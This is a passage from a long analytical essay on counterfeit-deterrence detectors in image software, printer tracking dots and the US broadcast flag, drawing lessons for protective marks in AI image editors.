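Adobe had bargaining power because the central banks needed their detector in the leading image editor and could not yet compel the company to include it. Adobe could send the detector back until it was accurate enough, and the banks had the money and patience to keep improving it. A photographers' association or university laboratory that offered AI companies a detector might get only one chance.

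The possibility of a law may also have influenced Adobe's decision. By late 2003, the European Central Bank (ECB) was consulting on a rule that would have made such detectors compulsory in the European Union. Adobe never cited this as a reason, and the central banks had been seeking the industry's cooperation since 2000. But a company that expected a legal requirement might well have preferred to join early, while it could still influence the design.

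### The quiet release

The central banks had asked Adobe not to publicize the CDS, so Adobe did not tell its customers about it. The news came out in January 2004, after a customer reported on an Adobe support forum that Photoshop CS behaved strangely when opening a picture of a $20 bill.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has published emails from the days that followed. On January 7, under the subject line "Cat's out of the bag", Connor wrote to Richard Wall, who represented the Bank of Canada in the CBCDG, that the online outcry had begun, somewhat later than expected. The banks had given Adobe a communication kit in advance, but it was mainly for answering journalists and customers by telephone and contained no statement suitable for an online forum. So Connor drafted one and asked Wall whether it was acceptable before posting it.

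Wall passed the draft on, and the next morning Eugenie Foster of the Federal Reserve circulated it to officials at other American agencies, including the Secret Service. Foster told them in *Cat's out of the bag* (2004) that the situation was developing much as the group had anticipated. Foster thought Adobe's comments were fine with a few minor edits and consistent with the CBCDG's communications policy. The group would also add an explanation of the CDS to its website, rulesforuse.org.

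Both sides had expected customers to find the feature and had decided not to explain it until they did. Adobe had also accepted that it would clear its explanation with the banks before giving it to customers. Nothing in the emails suggests that the banks forced Adobe to say anything untrue, and the draft was fairly candid. It named the CBCDG, confirmed that other manufacturers had already shipped products with the CDS, and admitted that the system would stop people from scanning their own banknotes even for legal purposes.

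Even so, according to CRN, customers flooded Adobe's message boards with complaints about censorship, and some feared that the company would later block other images, such as copyrighted or adult material. Stephen Burns, who led a Photoshop users' group in San Diego, objected that governments should enforce the law themselves and leave commercial software out of it. The security expert Bruce Schneier, however, praised the technology, and Spafford's main complaint was that Adobe should have told its customers prominently.

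Disclosure would not have satisfied Burns, who objected to the restriction itself, but it would have removed one source of suspicion. Customers who discover a hidden restriction by accident cannot know what else the program contains, and because the code was closed, Adobe could not fully reassure them. Connor promised that the CDS was not a step toward Adobe becoming Big Brother. Adobe's help page describes a system for banknotes only, which suggests that the feared spread to other images has not happened in the two decades since.

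The protest also did not lead Adobe to change the product. In the draft, Connor invited customers to report problems and called the CDS a first version that Adobe might improve, but did not offer to remove it or let users switch it off. Photoshop was the leading program in its market, and a designer who depended on it was unlikely to give it up over banknotes. AI image editors compete more closely, and if one refuses to edit a photo, the user can try another within a minute.

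### What the block costs lawful users

Many countries allow people to reproduce banknotes under certain conditions, for example in advertising or teaching, so the central banks promised to provide approved images. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's website directs users to each country's rules and to the official images where they exist. According to Connor's draft, designers in the United States could ask the Bureau of Engraving and Printing for images of the new $20 bill that Photoshop CS would open.

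This arrangement helps someone who needs a clean picture of a note for a brochure, but not someone whose own photo happens to include money. In December 2025, Robert Ripps, a Photoshop user, photographed a receipt together with the cash and found that Photoshop 2026 would not open the picture. According to the error message, the application did not support printing banknote images, but Ripps was not printing anything. In *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it*, a post on Adobe's forum, Ripps (2025) asked how merely opening such a photo could be illegal.

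Ripps cited an American law that permits color illustrations of US currency if they are one-sided and much smaller or larger than the real note, and if their maker destroys the files after their final use. Photoshop cannot check these conditions when a user opens a file, because they depend on how the user later prints the picture and what happens to the file afterward. It can only detect a banknote and refuse, so it blocks some legal uses.

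An Adobe community manager responded by explaining the CDS and linking to the help page. When Ripps pointed out that this did not answer the question, another forum member said that Photoshop had blocked photos of currency for as long as they could remember. No one offered a way to open the photo.

The detector correctly found real money in Ripps's photo, so this was not a false positive. The problem was the rule that any detected banknote leads to a refusal, which a more accurate detector would not have changed. A "do not edit" mark would likewise stop a newspaper from cropping a marked photo for a news story, even if the newspaper had a legal right to do so.

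No one has counted how many people the CDS has inconvenienced. The anger in 2004 came mostly from people who objected in principle, and later complaints like Ripps's come from a few who needed to edit a picture of cash. The total burden is probably small, which helps explain why Adobe has kept the system for more than twenty years. But a user who is blocked can't get an exception, because Photoshop has no procedure for proving an honest purpose.

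Products that contain the CDS show an error message, often with the address of the CBCDG's website, whereas GuardDoor returns a black picture without explanation.

### Two different signals on the same note

Newspapers in 2004 often attributed the block to a pattern of five tiny circles on modern banknotes. On the British £20 note of the time, the circles appeared as musical notes, and on the new $20 bill as the zeros of small yellow 20s in the background. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn identified the pattern, known as the EURion constellation, in 2002. The *Observer* reported in June 2004 that imaging software refused to handle a banknote when it found these circles.

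That explanation holds for color photocopiers but not for Photoshop. The copier that Murdoch tested refused to copy anything that contained the circles and copied everything else. Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro opened a piece of a £10 note that contained every known instance of the circles, but refused a very slightly larger piece even after Murdoch had blanked the circles out. They also refused a piece of a $20 bill that had no circles in it.

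The software must therefore detect something else, which the banks have never disclosed. Murdoch and Laurie found that it reacted most strongly to areas of fine lines printed at slightly varying angles, which printers use to distort scanned copies. Their analysis of the program also showed that it splits the image into segments and examines the frequencies in each, meaning how coarse or fine the patterns are. Many watermark detectors work similarly, which fits with the banks' choice of a watermarking company.

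A simple signal, such as the pattern of circles, is easy to detect but also easy to copy. Anyone can print the circles on other documents, such as concert tickets, and a copier that relies on the pattern will refuse to copy them. The banks published neither signal, but outsiders worked out the simple one well enough to describe it in a newspaper. The complex one would take more than a paragraph to describe.

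Even the complex signal can be forged, because people can copy it without understanding it. A small piece of a real banknote is enough to set off the detector, so in principle someone could paste one into an unrelated picture and make Photoshop refuse to open it. They would gain little, since the piece would be visible and the victim could open the picture in another program. People would have more reason to do this with an invisible "do not edit" mark that many services obeyed.

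### How well the detector works

Since the algorithm was secret, Murdoch studied it with a script that produced large numbers of altered banknote images, fed them to the software and recorded which ones it refused. These tests date from 2004, and Digimarc may have changed the detector considerably since, but they are still the most detailed public evidence on how the CDS behaves.

In one test, Murdoch took a high-resolution scan of a £20 note and, starting from points spread across it, looked for the smallest square piece that the software still recognized. The smallest was about 320 pixels wide, or roughly 1.5% of the scan's area, but other parts of the note needed a much larger piece. The signal is therefore repeated over much of the note, but unevenly, which helps explain how the software can react to a photo of only part of a note.

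Murdoch next measured how much distortion a piece of the note could undergo before the software stopped recognizing it. The tests used a standard program for attacking watermarks and covered compression, blurring, resizing, rotation and several other changes. Each change defeated the detector once it was strong enough. Some pieces were so close to the limit of detection that almost any change, even trimming the edge, made the software accept them. A whole note contains many more copies of the signal and would presumably tolerate more distortion.

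Murdoch could not produce a single false positive and concluded that Digimarc had tuned the detector to miss some banknotes rather than block other images. This is consistent with Adobe's account that it sent back less accurate versions. Murdoch's failure to find a false positive does not establish how often they occur, because even a few thousand test images would probably not reveal a one-in-a-million error. But Photoshop has had so many users since 2003 that someone would have noticed if the CDS regularly blocked pictures of wallpaper or lace.

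Accepting some misses to avoid false alarms makes sense for both the central banks and Adobe. A shopkeeper or a bank's sorting machine can still catch a counterfeit that the software misses, so the banks could tolerate some misses. Adobe needed to avoid annoying ordinary customers. A woman whose photo is turned into a fake nude has no similar later check, so she would want the detector to miss fewer cases, even if it wrongly blocked other users more often. An AI company would be more likely to choose as Adobe did.

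Murdoch also noticed that the software was quick to refuse complete banknotes and to open ordinary pictures, but took a few seconds longer on altered banknotes near the borderline. He suggested that the detector runs a series of tests, starting with fast, rough ones, and that each test adds to a score. The software stops as soon as the score is clearly high or clearly low, so only doubtful cases reach the slow, precise tests at the end. This would explain how Adobe could check every image without a noticeable delay. An AI service with hundreds of millions of uploads a day could use the same design to keep its costs down.

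All of this concerns images that reach the detector. Murdoch also thought a skilled programmer could probably alter Photoshop to skip the check, because the program runs on the user's own computer.

### The European law that never arrived

The ECB wanted more than voluntary cooperation. In a consultation that closed on December 19, 2003, it proposed a law requiring counterfeit deterrence technology in any equipment or software in the EU "capable of capturing images or transferring images into, or out of, computer systems". Newspapers reported that the aim was to have the law in place by the end of 2004.

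The proposal went to OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, which would have had to draft it. In May 2004, European Voice (2004) reported that OLAF had put the law "on ice" and considered legislation further away than a year earlier. OLAF wanted to see first whether voluntary agreements would be enough, and the CBCDG had already reached agreements with Adobe, Jasc and others. An ECB expert told the newspaper that the bank and the European Commission reserved the right to pursue a law if the talks failed.

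Ten days later, the *Observer* reported the opposite, that the EU would draft the measure by the end of the year. *Euro banknotes* (2004), an article in the ECB's August bulletin, describes the bank's "desire" for EU-wide legislation that would oblige manufacturers and importers to include the CBCDG's modules. This helps to reconcile the two accounts, since the ECB was still pressing for a law while the office responsible for drafting it preferred to wait.

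The law seems to have lapsed without a formal decision. The counterfeiting chapters of the ECB's *Annual Report 2004* and *Annual Report 2005* no longer mention it. The second report describes how the growing use of deterrence systems had significantly increased the workload of the center that evaluates them. According to a European Parliament summary, when the Commission later proposed to tighten the EU's main regulation against counterfeiting, the new duty fell on financial institutions, which would have to check notes and coins for fakes before putting them back into circulation. Adobe still says it included the CDS on request.

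The threat of a law may have persuaded enough manufacturers to join that the ECB no longer needed the law itself. The remark about reserving the right to legislate suggests that the negotiators knew the threat gave them leverage. But it is hard to tell how much the threat contributed, because Adobe released Photoshop CS two months before the consultation closed, and its decision also covered the United States, where no such law was in prospect.

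The proposal's breadth was another obstacle, because almost any program can move an image from one place to another. Murdoch and Laurie asked whether the law would apply to Perl, a general programming language, to the core of the Linux operating system, or to GCC, a tool that turns source code into working programs. A legislator who wanted AI systems to obey protective signals would also have to decide how far the law should reach, because a general-purpose model can edit images, write a program that edits them, or tell the user which program to download.

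### GIMP and other open-source editors

GIMP, a free, open-source alternative to Photoshop, already existed in 2003. Its license, the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes the program to make its source code available too. The source code of the CDS, the banks' detector, was closed even to the companies that used it. Murdoch and Laurie concluded that GIMP could not lawfully have included the CDS, even if its developers had wanted to.

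Opening the code would not have solved the problem because, as Murdoch and Laurie pointed out, counterfeiters could then remove the detector. The journalist Declan McCullagh made the same point about the proposed EU law in *Eurocrats order software to include do-not-copy-currency feature* (2004). McCullagh expected that if GIMP's developers added such a feature, users could turn it off when building the program from source. McCullagh also doubted that volunteers in California would feel bound by a European rule.

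This is a clear case of open-source leakage. Someone blocked by Photoshop can legally install another editor for free, without any special skill, so the refusal cannot stop anyone willing to spend half an hour on the problem.

Murdoch and Laurie allowed that this might not matter if the goal was only to prevent casual counterfeiting, which was roughly what worried the banks. The *Observer* described a "cottage industry" of people who made notes with home scanners and laser printers, often just good enough to fool a ticket machine. Someone could feed a fake £20 note into the machine, buy a £2 train ticket and collect £18 in real change. Some of these people were opportunists who would have given up at an error message, and others would have looked for a way around it, but nobody has measured the proportions.

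GIMP users might still encounter the CDS in their scanner software or printer driver, and a color copier would check for the EURion circles. Color laser printers also print identification dots, which can help the police trace a fake. The banks therefore never depended on Photoshop alone. They also didn't need to persuade volunteer programmers, because scanners and printers come from fairly few companies, which sell physical goods and have a reputation to protect.

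### Did the system reduce counterfeiting?

The best figures come from the euro area, where the ECB counts the fake notes withdrawn from circulation. Its *Biannual information on euro banknote counterfeiting* (2007) gives the totals for the years around the release of Photoshop CS.

| Year | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 231,000 | 312,000 |
| 2004 | 307,000 | 287,000 |
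| 2005 | 293,000 | 286,000 |
| 2006 | 300,000 | 265,000 |

Counterfeiting rose sharply during 2003, then stopped rising at about the time the CDS reached the public. The newness of the euro is a more ordinary explanation for this pattern than the software. Euro cash had existed only since January 2002, so the number of fakes started from zero and was bound to rise while counterfeiters learned to copy the notes. Any such rise levels off eventually. The CDS also cannot have had much effect in its first few months, when most people still used older programs, scanners and printers.

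Later figures do not show a lasting decline either. According to EUbusiness, authorities withdrew 353,000 counterfeits in the second half of 2013, ten years after Photoshop CS came out. That is more than in any half-year in the table.

Banque de France's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports about 444,000 fakes in 2025, a fifth fewer than in 2024. That is 14 counterfeits per million genuine notes in circulation, one of the lowest levels since the launch of the euro. The rate was much higher in 2004, at about 67 per million, with 594,000 counterfeits and an average of 8.9 billion genuine notes.

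Most of that improvement comes from the growth in genuine notes. The 2025 figures imply that almost 32 billion are now in circulation, more than three times as many as in 2004. With only 8.9 billion notes in circulation, 444,000 counterfeits would have amounted to about 50 per million. The number of counterfeits has fallen by a quarter in 21 years, a much smaller improvement. People also keep many of the additional notes as savings at home or abroad, where counterfeiters have little chance to mix in their own.

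Over the same period, the ECB also trained cash handlers, advised the police and, from 2013, introduced a second series of banknotes with better security features. Counterfeiters changed too. The ECB's *Opinion of the European Central Bank* (2025), on an EU program against counterfeiting, mentions the growing supply of high-quality fakes and imitation security features on the internet, and counterfeiting hotspots in Türkiye and China. Professional counterfeiters abroad are unlikely to depend on an unmodified copy of Photoshop.

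To isolate the effect of the CDS, one would need to know at least how many fakes people made with scanners, image editors and office printers, and how that number changed as the detector spread. The ECB's half-yearly statistics break down counterfeits only by denomination. Even a breakdown by production method would omit the fakes that the CDS prevented, for example when Photoshop blocked a scan from opening. Comparing the euro with a currency that the CDS does not protect would not help much, since the ECB warns that currencies differ too much in value and circulation for such comparisons.

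The evidence is therefore compatible with either a useful effect on casual counterfeiters or almost no effect. The CDS did not end digital counterfeiting. In its 2025 opinion, the ECB still lists "a wide range of digital imaging hardware and software" among the tools that counterfeiters use. The central banks have nevertheless continued to pay for the system, because its cost is small compared with the value of the currency and they do not need proof that it works as long as they think it probably helps.

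### Banknotes and AI image generators

The arrangement seems likely to last. Wikipedia's article *Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group* lists central banks in 34 countries plus the ECB as members and reports that the group's contract with Digimarc now runs through 2029. The central banks still pay Digimarc for the work, although Digimarc (2025) reported that its income from them in the third quarter of 2025 was $0.7 million lower than a year earlier. A detector needs steady funding because someone has to test that it still works as banknotes and software change. None of the proposals for protecting private photos has a comparable source of money.

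In its November 2025 opinion, the ECB welcomed the EU's plan to address both the threats AI poses to the currency and the use of AI in investigations. The opinion describes deterrence systems such as the CDS as a current part of the response to digital counterfeiting. It does not name any AI company that has adopted such a system or call for a law requiring AI companies to adopt one.

Technically, an AI editor could use the CDS much as Photoshop does. If a user uploaded a scan of a banknote, the detector could examine it before the model processed it. The system would be more secure than in Photoshop, because users could not alter the code.

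If someone instead asks an image generator in words to draw a €50 note, no marked image enters the system, so the detector has nothing to find. The company could run the CDS on the finished picture, but a model that draws a banknote from what it learned in training may not reproduce the fine lines that the CDS detects. Murdoch's tests suggest that small deviations could make the detector miss the note. Such a picture would also make a poor counterfeit, at least until models can draw the lines correctly, and then the detector might work again.

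AI developers can also detect banknotes without an embedded signal, an option Adobe lacked in 2003. A modern image model can recognize a banknote by its appearance, and a moderation filter can then apply whatever rule the company chooses. The filter could refuse a flat, full-size image of a €50 note but allow a photo of a receipt with some cash beside it, which would have avoided the problem Ripps had. Banknotes therefore give AI developers less reason to adopt protective signals than they gave Adobe. Private photos are harder to filter this way, because a picture of a woman on a beach doesn't show whether she has agreed to let strangers edit it.

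## The identification dots printed by color laser printers

Before the central banks approached Adobe about Photoshop, they were worried about color copiers. Their talks with copier manufacturers also covered a different kind of mark, which the machine adds to what it prints. Many color laser printers and copiers cover each page with a faint pattern of yellow dots, which researchers call a machine identification code. Police can use the pattern to find out which machine produced the page.

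The printer prints whatever the user wants and adds a code of dots so that someone can trace the page later. The dots don't make any machine stop, so they are not a protective signal. But the central banks also wanted copiers that refused to copy banknotes, and they discussed both ideas with the same manufacturers at the same time, so the records show how the companies responded to each.

### How to read the dots

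In 2005, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) decoded the pattern from Xerox's DocuColor line of office machines. According to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, these machines repeat a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows across every color page. The yellow dots barely show on white paper but look black under blue light, so a blue flashlight and a magnifying glass are enough to find them.

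Each column after the first represents a number. The bottom seven rows are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, from the bottom up, and the reader adds up the rows that have a dot. The top row and the first column only help to catch mistakes. The printer fills them in so that every column, and every row below the top one, has an odd number of dots. If the reader overlooks a dot, one row and one column will usually have an even number of dots, and the missing dot belongs where they cross.

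Earlier that year, EFF had published the complete grid from a test page printed on a DocuColor 12 at a San Francisco copy shop. EFF could not yet read it and thought the code might be encrypted. The decoding program that EFF (2005) later released gives the meaning of each column, so the test page is now easy to read.

| Column | Rows with a dot | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32, 16, 2 | 50 | Minute |
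| 5 | 8, 4 | 12 | Hour |
| 6 | 16, 4, 1 | 21 | Day |
| 7 | 4, 2 | 6 | Month |
| 8 | 4, 1 | 5 | Year (2005) |
| 14 | 16, 4, 1 | 21 | Serial number, digits 1 and 2 |
| 13 | 4, 1 | 05 | Serial number, digits 3 and 4 |
| 12 | 16, 8, 4 | 28 | Serial number, digits 5 and 6 |
| 11 | 32, 16, 8, 1 | 57 | Serial number, digits 7 and 8 |

The machine's clock read 12:50 on June 21, 2005, and its serial number was 21052857. On models with six-digit serial numbers, column 14 is not part of the number. All the rows and columns pass the error check.

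The code was not encrypted. Cheung reports in *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots* that the team solved it in about a week, spent less than $1,000 and photographed the dots with a $60 children's microscope. Xerox had indicated that only the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, could read the dots, according to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*.

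The police need sales records to trace a printer's serial number to its owner. *Tracking counterfeits through laser printers* (Canton, 2008) describes a case in which the Dutch railway police knew which model had printed some fake tickets and asked a distributor to identify the machine's buyer. The distributor's records showed only the batch the printer had arrived in, so the police left with sales information for about 100 printers. Comparing two pages requires no records. Seth Schoen of EFF pointed out in Fox News' *secret tracking codes found in laser printers* that anyone who can see the codes can tell whether a signed document and an anonymous one came from the same printer.

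### What the central banks wanted from copier makers

Much of the evidence about the dots' origin comes from freedom-of-information requests that EFF sent to ten US federal agencies. One of them, the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (2008), which prints American banknotes, released 650 pages.

The released files include a letter from Armand (1995), who chaired the steering committee of a counterfeiting study group, to Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. The G10 central banks, European banknote printers and Australia had set up the group in January 1993. It negotiated with the Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA), whose members made all the world's color copiers at the time.

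Armand described three systems. A later summary by Stone (1998), of the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, shows what became of them.

| System | What the copier does | Status in July 1995 | Status in mid-1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing code | Adds a code identifying the machine | Already in use | In use by police in several countries |
| Common mark | Refuses to copy when it recognizes a mark on the banknote | Ready for new copiers from about August 1996 | Going into new color laser copiers from all major makers |
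| Fibers in the paper | Refuses to copy when it detects the fibers | Makers reluctant | Original version rejected, new version under study |

The common mark is probably the pattern of small circles that color copiers still detect. Omron, a Japanese electronics company, developed it for the JBMA, and the manufacturers signed an agreement to put the detector in all production lines started after January 1, 1997. So the manufacturers were willing to build in a refusal to copy banknotes.

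The copier makers objected to adding a second detector. The fiber system used microwaves, which they had no experience with, and they feared it would not work properly with the rest of the machine. Armand admitted that two detectors would make copiers more expensive and affect their competitiveness. The central banks considered both detectors essential and decided to send a delegation to Japan to argue for them, but three years later they still had only one.

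The tracing code was much less trouble. The manufacturers developed it themselves and had it working before either refusal system was ready. It did not need to recognize a banknote, so it could not mistake another document for one, and the banks did not have to redesign their notes or change the paper.

### Pressure without a law

Armand wrote that the JBMA had developed the tracing system "voluntarily". EFF, citing a 2004 *PC World* report, describes it as a response to a Secret Service request. Both accounts could be true if the Secret Service asked before the industry offered a solution, but the released letters do not show who acted first.

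The manufacturers had reason to expect restrictions on their machines if they did nothing. In 1995, the central banks' steering committee thought that legislation might eventually be necessary to keep out copiers and scanners without adequate protection, and it set up a group of experts to study the legal issues. In Quartz's *Computer printers have been quietly embedding tracking codes in documents for decades*, Peter Crean, a research fellow at Xerox, similarly says that the United States might have tried to block imports of Xerox's early color machines from Japan if they had lacked the code. Quartz adds that no American law required the code.

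In a written reply to Satu Hassi, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, the justice commissioner Frattini said the European Commission was not aware of any specific national or European rules on tracking mechanisms in color printers (*Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission*, 2008). He added that the codes do not necessarily contain personal data, but that using them to identify people might violate their rights to privacy and data protection. Research quoted in *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* (Schneier, 2014) concluded that no law required the codes or prevented manufacturers from dropping them or letting customers opt out.

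The banks had therefore used the possibility of import restrictions as leverage before the European Central Bank proposed its law on banknote detection. In both cases, the industry cooperated and no such law followed. An import ban is a credible threat against a company that sells heavy machines through customs, but it would do little against an AI developer whose users download a model or open a website in another country.

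### Eleven years of secrecy

The system seems to have started operating in 1993, according to *Tracking dots in printers* (O'Huiginn, 2016), a history based mainly on government documents. Investigators read the codes with a program the JBMA supplied on a floppy disk. The program identified the manufacturer from a scan of the counterfeit, and the manufacturer then identified the machine free of charge. By 1998, about 23 countries had the program.

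The manufacturers controlled it tightly. Draft rules that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997) passed to the Secret Service would allow only a country's central bank or national police headquarters to order it. The country's embassy in Japan or the central banks' study group would have to confirm who was asking. Each country would name one custodian, who would promise that nobody else would ask about the program's details.

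Most manufacturers didn't tell customers about the tracking, although a few mentioned it in their documentation. Some technically minded people already knew. In December 1999, a contributor to Slashdot's *ids in color copies* explained that every color copy contained a serial number and that the Treasury could easily pressure the manufacturers because there were so few. The wider public learned of the dots only in late 2004, when *PC World* reported on them.

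By contrast, the CDS stayed secret for only about three months, because it visibly blocked a user. A page with yellow dots looks normal, so nobody has a problem to report. Users would notice an AI refusal too, so a company could hardly expect to keep it secret for eleven years.

Secrecy also made it easier for the authorities to find new uses for the dots. Crean told EFF that Xerox identified machines only for suspected counterfeits of currency, not for pamphlets or letters. But O'Huiginn found that by 2007, Europol, the EU's police agency, was handling more tracing requests about other documents than about forged euros. Investigators had gone well beyond banknotes, and no specific law prevented this. The requests don't prove that the police were hunting for dissidents, since some of the other documents may also have been forgeries, such as fake tickets.

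### Which printers leave marks

The largest published study comes from the Technical University of Dresden. Techdirt's *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots* (2018) reports that Timo Richter, Stephan Escher and their colleagues examined 1,286 pages from 141 printers made by 18 manufacturers. They found four coding systems, one previously unknown, with grids of 48, 64, 69 or 98 points. They also released free software that can obscure the dots on a user's own printouts.

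Four systems are few for so many manufacturers, so some brands probably got the code with parts or whole machines from another company. Crean describes something similar at Xerox, which "went along with it" because the machines it received already contained the code.

An older survey, EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots*, found dots on about three-quarters of the Hewlett-Packard models and all of the DocuColor models it covers, but on none of its 14 Oki and 4 Samsung models. A printer without visible dots may still mark its pages another way, and EFF warned in 2017 that all recent commercial color laser printers probably contain some kind of tracking code. EFF no longer updates the list, so a buyer cannot rely on it to choose an untraceable printer today.

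Inkjet printers are the main exception. As far as EFF knows, only color laser printers and similar machines deliberately include their serial numbers in what they print. The open-source printer that the French company Open Tools announced in 2025 is an inkjet, so it does not show whether volunteers could build a color laser printer without the code.

Open-source software undermines the dots much less than it undermines the CDS. The printer adds the dots, so new software on the computer does not remove them. Avoiding them usually means buying a different printer, and most people have no reason to, since the dots never stop them from printing anything.

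### The Reality Winner case

The best-known case involving the dots is that of Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. In May 2017, Winner printed a classified report on Russian attempts to interfere in the 2016 American election and mailed it to *The Intercept*. In June, the news site published a scan that still showed the yellow dots. The security researcher Robert Graham decoded them and found that the page had been printed on May 9.

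Winner was already under arrest when the scan appeared, although many people concluded that the dots had given her away. The FBI's affidavit describes a simpler investigation. Reporters had shown the government a copy to check that it was genuine, and creases in the pages suggested that someone had carried a printout out of the building. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and one of them, Winner, had used a work computer to email *The Intercept*.

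The affidavit does not mention the dots. Investigators may have read them in the reporters' copy, but they did not need to, because a print log can identify who printed a document. A printer's serial number cannot do that in an office where several people share the printer. The case shows that a published scan can preserve the code, but not that the code identified anyone.

### Why tracing was easier to accept than refusing

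The manufacturers could cooperate at little cost. In 1997, the JBMA drafted a budget of 29 million yen over six years, about $240,000 at the time, for the decoding program. It assumed contributions of 500,000 yen from each copier maker and 5 million yen in total, which implies ten companies. Secret Service records released later also named ten companies, according to Dave_Minsky's *FOIA Request Shows Which Printer Companies Cooperated With US Government*. The budget excludes the cost of adding the code to each machine, but the dots use toner that color printers already contain.

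Nearly all the large manufacturers added the dots, so none had to fear losing customers to a competitor that didn't, and most customers did not know the dots existed. If an AI editor refused marked photos, users would notice and could switch to a competitor that accepted them.

The dots therefore show that a small industry will quietly help governments when doing so is cheap and customers do not notice. They are much weaker evidence of whether companies will turn customers away. Better evidence on that question, from the same negotiations, is the common mark, which the manufacturers accepted only for banknotes.

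The closest AI equivalent to the dots is the hidden watermark that Google and other companies put in the pictures their models generate. Some laws now require these watermarks. They usually identify the company or model, while a printer's code identifies one machine. An AI editor could identify individual users by hiding an account number in every picture it produces. If a stranger used it to undress the woman in the holiday photo, the police could then ask the company whose account it was. This might deter some people, and the company would not have to detect a mark or refuse anyone's request. But the fake would already exist, and every lawful user's pictures would be traceable too.

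## The broadcast flag and other copy-control marks

The copier makers added their dots without being legally required to, and Adobe built in banknote detection on request, while a proposed European mandate was never adopted. For digital television, an American regulator ordered manufacturers to obey a mark, but a federal court struck down the order less than two months before the deadline, so it never took effect.

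The broadcast flag was a short code in a digital television signal that marked a program as one that receivers should not let spread freely, especially over the internet. TV Tech's *FCC Approves Broadcast Flag* explains that the flag consisted only of bits added to the signal, and other technology had to protect the program. Stations broadcast their programs unencrypted, so a receiver that ignored the flag got a perfect picture and could send it anywhere.

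### Why the studios wanted a flag

Film studios worried that viewers would copy digital broadcasts without losing quality and share them online. The studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), took this concern to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting. Studios and broadcasters warned that without protection, the best programs would move from free television to pay channels.

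Between November 2001 and June 2002, more than 80 representatives of the film, broadcasting, cable, electronics and computer industries tried to agree on a system. They agreed on the code, but not on how well devices had to resist tampering or who would approve the technologies that protected a flagged program. The FCC had to decide these questions in its order *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003).

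Critics told the FCC that the danger was exaggerated. One estimated that uploading an hour of high-definition television could take four days on an ordinary home connection. EFF added that the programs already circulating online came from analog broadcasts and cable, which the flag would not cover. The FCC conceded that the threat was not imminent, but it wanted to act before households bought so many receivers without flag detection that the studios would no longer trust broadcast television.

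Encryption would have protected programs better, but it would have made every existing digital receiver useless without new equipment. Digimarc, which wrote the banknote detector, and Macrovision, another copy-protection company, proposed a watermark that could have survived conversion to analog, but the FCC considered the technology immature. It chose the flag because manufacturers could add it quickly and cheaply and old receivers would keep working.

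### What a compliant receiver had to do

In December 2003, the FCC published rules that let a receiver send a flagged program only to certain places. The rules applied to products with a demodulator, the component that turns a received television signal into digital data. From July 1, 2005, they barred anyone from selling or distributing a newly made product of this kind in the United States unless it obeyed the flag.

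| Destination | Condition |
|---|---|
| Analog output | None |
| Signal retransmitted in a television format | The flag stays in the signal |
| Digital output | Protected by a technology the FCC has approved |
| Digital recording | Tied to the device that made it, or made with an approved method |
| Unprotected digital monitor connection on a computer | At most 350,000 pixels per frame |

A full high-definition frame has about 2.1 million pixels, so the last condition reduced the pixel count to roughly a sixth. Viewers could still record as many programs as they liked, but a recording might not play on their other devices. The FCC acknowledged that older DVD players could not play discs from a compliant recorder.

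The rules also gave manufacturers a reason to include a flag detector. A receiver had to restrict a program it had not checked almost as tightly as a flagged one, and could leave a program unrestricted only after checking it and finding no flag. Developers of AI image editors have the opposite incentive, because an editor that never looks for a "do not edit" mark can edit every photo.

The flag was easy to detect because it had a defined place in the data. A receiver did not have to judge whether a blurry pattern resembled a watermark, so false positives would have been very rare. The FCC expected the cost to manufacturers to be negligible. Thomson and Zenith told the FCC that they planned to include flag detection in some 2004 models, ahead of the deadline, and Mitsubishi said it might do the same.

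Legitimate users had more to lose from correct detections than from false ones, because broadcasters could flag anything they transmitted, including news and old films whose copyright had expired. Consumer and library groups asked for an exemption for news and public-interest programs, but the FCC did not want to decide which programs deserved protection. Commissioners Michael Copps and Jonathan Adelstein dissented in part because the rules allowed the flag on public-domain material.

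The FCC could not have settled this privately with a few companies, as the central banks did with about ten copier makers. To estimate how many small businesses the rules might affect, the FCC counted 554 American establishments that made audio and video equipment, 1,215 that made broadcasting and wireless equipment, and 563 computer manufacturers. Most probably never made a television receiver, but any could have started. A single popular product without support for the flag would have undermined the system.

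### Tamper resistance and GNU Radio

A receiver that obeyed the flag was of little use to the studios if its owner could easily switch off the detector. The MPAA and five electronics companies wanted devices that could resist tampering by experts. The FCC required only protection that could not be defeated "merely by an ordinary user using generally-available tools or equipment". Its list of such tools included screwdrivers, soldering irons, and software analysis programs such as debuggers and decompilers, but excluded tools made specifically to defeat copy protection.

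The FCC accepted that some people would get around the flag and compared it to a speed bump. It cited the encryption on DVDs, which hackers had broken years earlier. Software for copying the discs was available online, yet DVD sales and rentals had brought in a record $11.6 billion in 2002. The FCC concluded that weak protection was enough to deter most customers from copying. The figures fit that conclusion, but we would also expect them if most people preferred to buy or rent discs and the encryption made little difference.

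Even the lower standard was a serious problem for open-source receivers. GNU Radio is a free toolkit that does in software what a radio's circuits normally do. Its developers wrote code for demodulating American digital television, so that a computer with suitable hardware for capturing the signal could receive broadcasts.

GNU Radio's developers could have added a flag detector, but as with GIMP, users could have removed it from the source code with free, widely available tools, so even a version that obeyed the flag would probably have failed the tamper-resistance rule. They could not simply have hidden the code either, because GNU Radio has the same license as GIMP.

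The consequences would have been much worse for GNU Radio than for GIMP. No law required image editors to include the banknote detector, whereas the flag rules would have made it illegal to distribute a television receiver without adequate protection. The rules covered only sale and distribution, so a hobbyist could probably still have written one at home, but open-source projects depend on sharing code.

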